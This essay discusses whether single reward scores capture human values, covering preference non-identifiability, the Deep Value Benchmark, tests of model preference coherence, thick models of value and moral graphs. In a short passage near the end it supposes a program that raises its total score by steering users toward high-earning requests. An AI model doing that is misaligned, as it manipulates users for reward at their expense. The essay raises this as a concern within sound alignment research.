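Even choices that fit a single score perfectly may not show what a person values. Suppose a woman gives a stranger $5 of her $10 whenever he is watching. She may care about him, or she may be ashamed to be seen keeping everything. Both motives explain every gift so far. But an AI assistant that handles her money should treat them differently:

| What the assistant could do | If she cares about him | If she is ashamed |
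|---|---|---|
| Send him $5 anonymously | She would be glad | She would rather keep it |
| Keep her from meeting him | She would object | She would be relieved |
| Find him help that makes the gift unnecessary | She would be glad | She may still feel she must give |

More data would often settle why a person made a particular choice. When students took the $9 exit, they showed something about their motives that their planned gifts had not. But developers have to think of offering such an exit, and comparisons between two written replies seldom include one. A rater who picks the reply that praises honesty may value honesty, or may not want her employer to see her pick the other.

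Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is more general, a result that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarizes. A person's behavior depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it, and we observe only the behavior. A man who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or he may hate tea and reliably choose what he likes least. He orders tea every time in either case, so watching him longer doesn't help. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because "always choose the worst" is about as simple as "always choose the best".

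Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use limited time and attention sensibly. The assistant would then attribute mistakes to haste or to the difficulty of the problem, and give more weight to choices people made after thinking longer. This assumption rules out the perverse tea drinker, but it doesn't separate care from shame, since neither is a mistake. To tell them apart, an assistant needs other information about the woman, such as what she says about her reasons or what she does when nobody will know.

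### Guessing the value behind a choice

When a person's choices fit two explanations, a program still has to favour one. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of explanation language models favour. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to be in family medicine. A good assistant would recommend another doctor who explains things well, whatever her specialty, while a poor one would recommend any family doctor.

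In the test, a model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always prefers, for example, an AI tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never adapts. The deep value (avoiding harm) and the shallow feature (adapting to users) therefore predict the choices equally well. The model then has to predict whether the same user would choose a tool that avoids harm but never adapts or one that corrects past errors and adapts.

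Ashkinaze and colleagues took the deep values from two established lists, W. D. Ross's moral duties and Shalom Schwartz's basic values. For the shallow features, they had people rate candidates such as formal or informal address, and kept 20 that the raters considered shallow, neutral and widely applicable. Each model answered 12,000 test questions.

On average, the nine models followed the value in 30 percent of cases and the shallow feature in the rest. Every model followed the value less than half the time, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the share somewhat, but it stayed below half.

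The users' choices fitted both explanations equally well, so these results don't show that the models misread the evidence. A user who always picked the adaptive tool might care most about adaptiveness. But someone with no idea which feature mattered should guess each about equally often, and most people would probably guess the moral one. The models more often guessed the other feature. The test used models from 2025, and it concerns how finished models learn from examples in a request, not how developers train reward models. It still gives critics of preference learning some of their best data, because it shows a program settling an ambiguous case in a way that many users would dislike.

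### Whether chatbots choose consistently

Training a chatbot towards higher scores doesn't guarantee that its own choices fit a utility function. A 2025 study led by Mantas Mazeika reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models have more coherent ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected that one can often fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and that a better test is whether the choices change sensibly when an option improves.

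They took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. Models then chose between every version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times for each pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement. Ajayi and colleagues counted how many of these seven-step sequences had no reversals:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
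|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped at every size. Size itself did not reliably help, as the middle-sized model did best both times.

A sequence that otherwise rises steadily can fail the measure because of a single lost vote out of 20, which could happen with a noisy but sound utility function. A model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, even though it shows no sensitivity to the improvements. The models also had to choose, so some reversals may come from pairs for which a model has no settled ranking. Ajayi and colleagues use further measures to separate small dips from larger failures. Their results are a good reason to doubt that these models have one stable ranking, but they are weak evidence about people, who may be more or less consistent than the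 programs trained on their choices.

### Recording reasons as well as choices

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the mistake is to treat preferences as basic. In their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a score records only the result. A person first evaluates each option in several respects, such as how honest and how kind it is. She then tries to weigh these against each other, which may leave some options unranked. Finally she decides, with or without a full ranking. In one of their examples, a person must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have clear views about freedom and about poverty, but none about which option is better overall.

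Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject scores altogether. People buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to weigh price against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can serve them well. They object to carrying a score from one setting into another. Raters who judge how well a reply follows instructions aren't judging whether following those instructions is good for the user's life. For assistants that help people over long periods, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards for a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. Such standards might bar an assistant from pushing an undecided graduate towards law. But standards can conflict too, as when an assistant must be both frank and kind, and people would then have to agree on how to weigh them.

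In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose recording values in a structured form that includes reasons, which they call "thick models of value". If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. A thick model would try to record which it is. It could also note that she values honesty because it makes trust possible, or looks after her health to be there for her children. Edelman and colleagues also find plain written principles inadequate, because a word like "health" can mean too many things. They imagine an assistant that asks the user what health means to them and learns that it is vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

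This comes close to what Taylor wanted from strong evaluation, since the record would show why a person refuses cake, not only that she does. It would also help with the $5 gift. But people can be wrong about their reasons, or too ashamed to give them. A woman who gives from shame may say that she cares. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is "still mostly theoretical" and has few working examples.

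The best-known trial is an earlier one by three of the same researchers, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each person to find the value behind their first answer. Participants then compared values and said which was wiser for the situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", a network of values with arrows pointing to the wiser ones. About 89 percent of participants felt the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest.

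Those figures are encouraging for such divisive topics, but they measure satisfaction with a process and don't show that the graph predicts what people would want in a new situation better than a score does. A graph also has the old difficulties. Arrows from different people can run in a circle, and two values may have no arrow between them, so a chatbot that relies on the graph may still have to choose without a ranking.

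### The case for one score

The simplest argument for scores is that a chatbot has to send some reply, whatever the user's values are like, and a score is a convenient way to pick one. Critics can answer that the reply could be "it depends what matters to you," a question, or a fair account of both sides. Defenders can respond that a reward model can score such replies like any others, just as a utility function can give the coin toss its own number. But raters have to see these replies among their options and be willing to reward them. The need to act also doesn't show that the person had a ranking, any more than having to go or stay showed that Sartre's student had one.

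Another argument is that developers can add context. A reward model already takes the request into account, so it can score frankness highly in one conversation and tact highly in another. Developers can also let users choose a mode or describe themselves. This resolves many cases of menu-dependence, as well as disagreements that arise because raters' circumstances differ.

Even when scores take context into account, however, they can't be compared across requests. Raters compare replies to the same request, and the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to the score of every reply about recipes and nothing to replies about grief would therefore leave all the predictions unchanged, just as adding W(menu) left Norma's choices unchanged. The data don't show whether a good recipe is worth more than good advice about a death. This doesn't matter if a program uses the scores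 only to choose a reply to the current request. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about a program that tries to raise its total score over many conversations. Such a program would have an incentive to steer users towards the requests that earn the most, which could be ones that scored high by accident.

Finally, an approximation may be good enough. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well, and credits training from human feedback with making ChatGPT's success possible. That success is evidence that single scores capture much of what people like in a reply. Simple models also predicted most of an individual's forced choices between kidney patients. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call utility functions approximations at best, so the disagreement is partly about how much the errors matter. In the example of the three replies, scores pick the right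 winner between A and improved A, and their only error is to favour one side of an even split. That error matters little when a chatbot suggests films, but more when it advises millions of people on whether to break with their parents.

The defenders' data come mostly from ordinary requests, where people's different reasons seldom call for different choices. The critics have shown that no set of scores fits some pooled choices, and that language models often rely on the wrong feature when the evidence is ambiguous. But support for the critics' alternatives comes mainly from theorems, simulations and one survey of how people felt about a process. A fairer test would train one chatbot on scores and another on recorded reasons from the same people. Both would face situations in which care and shame call for different actions, such as giving a gift that nobody will ever know about, and those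 people would judge which chatbot had done what they wanted.
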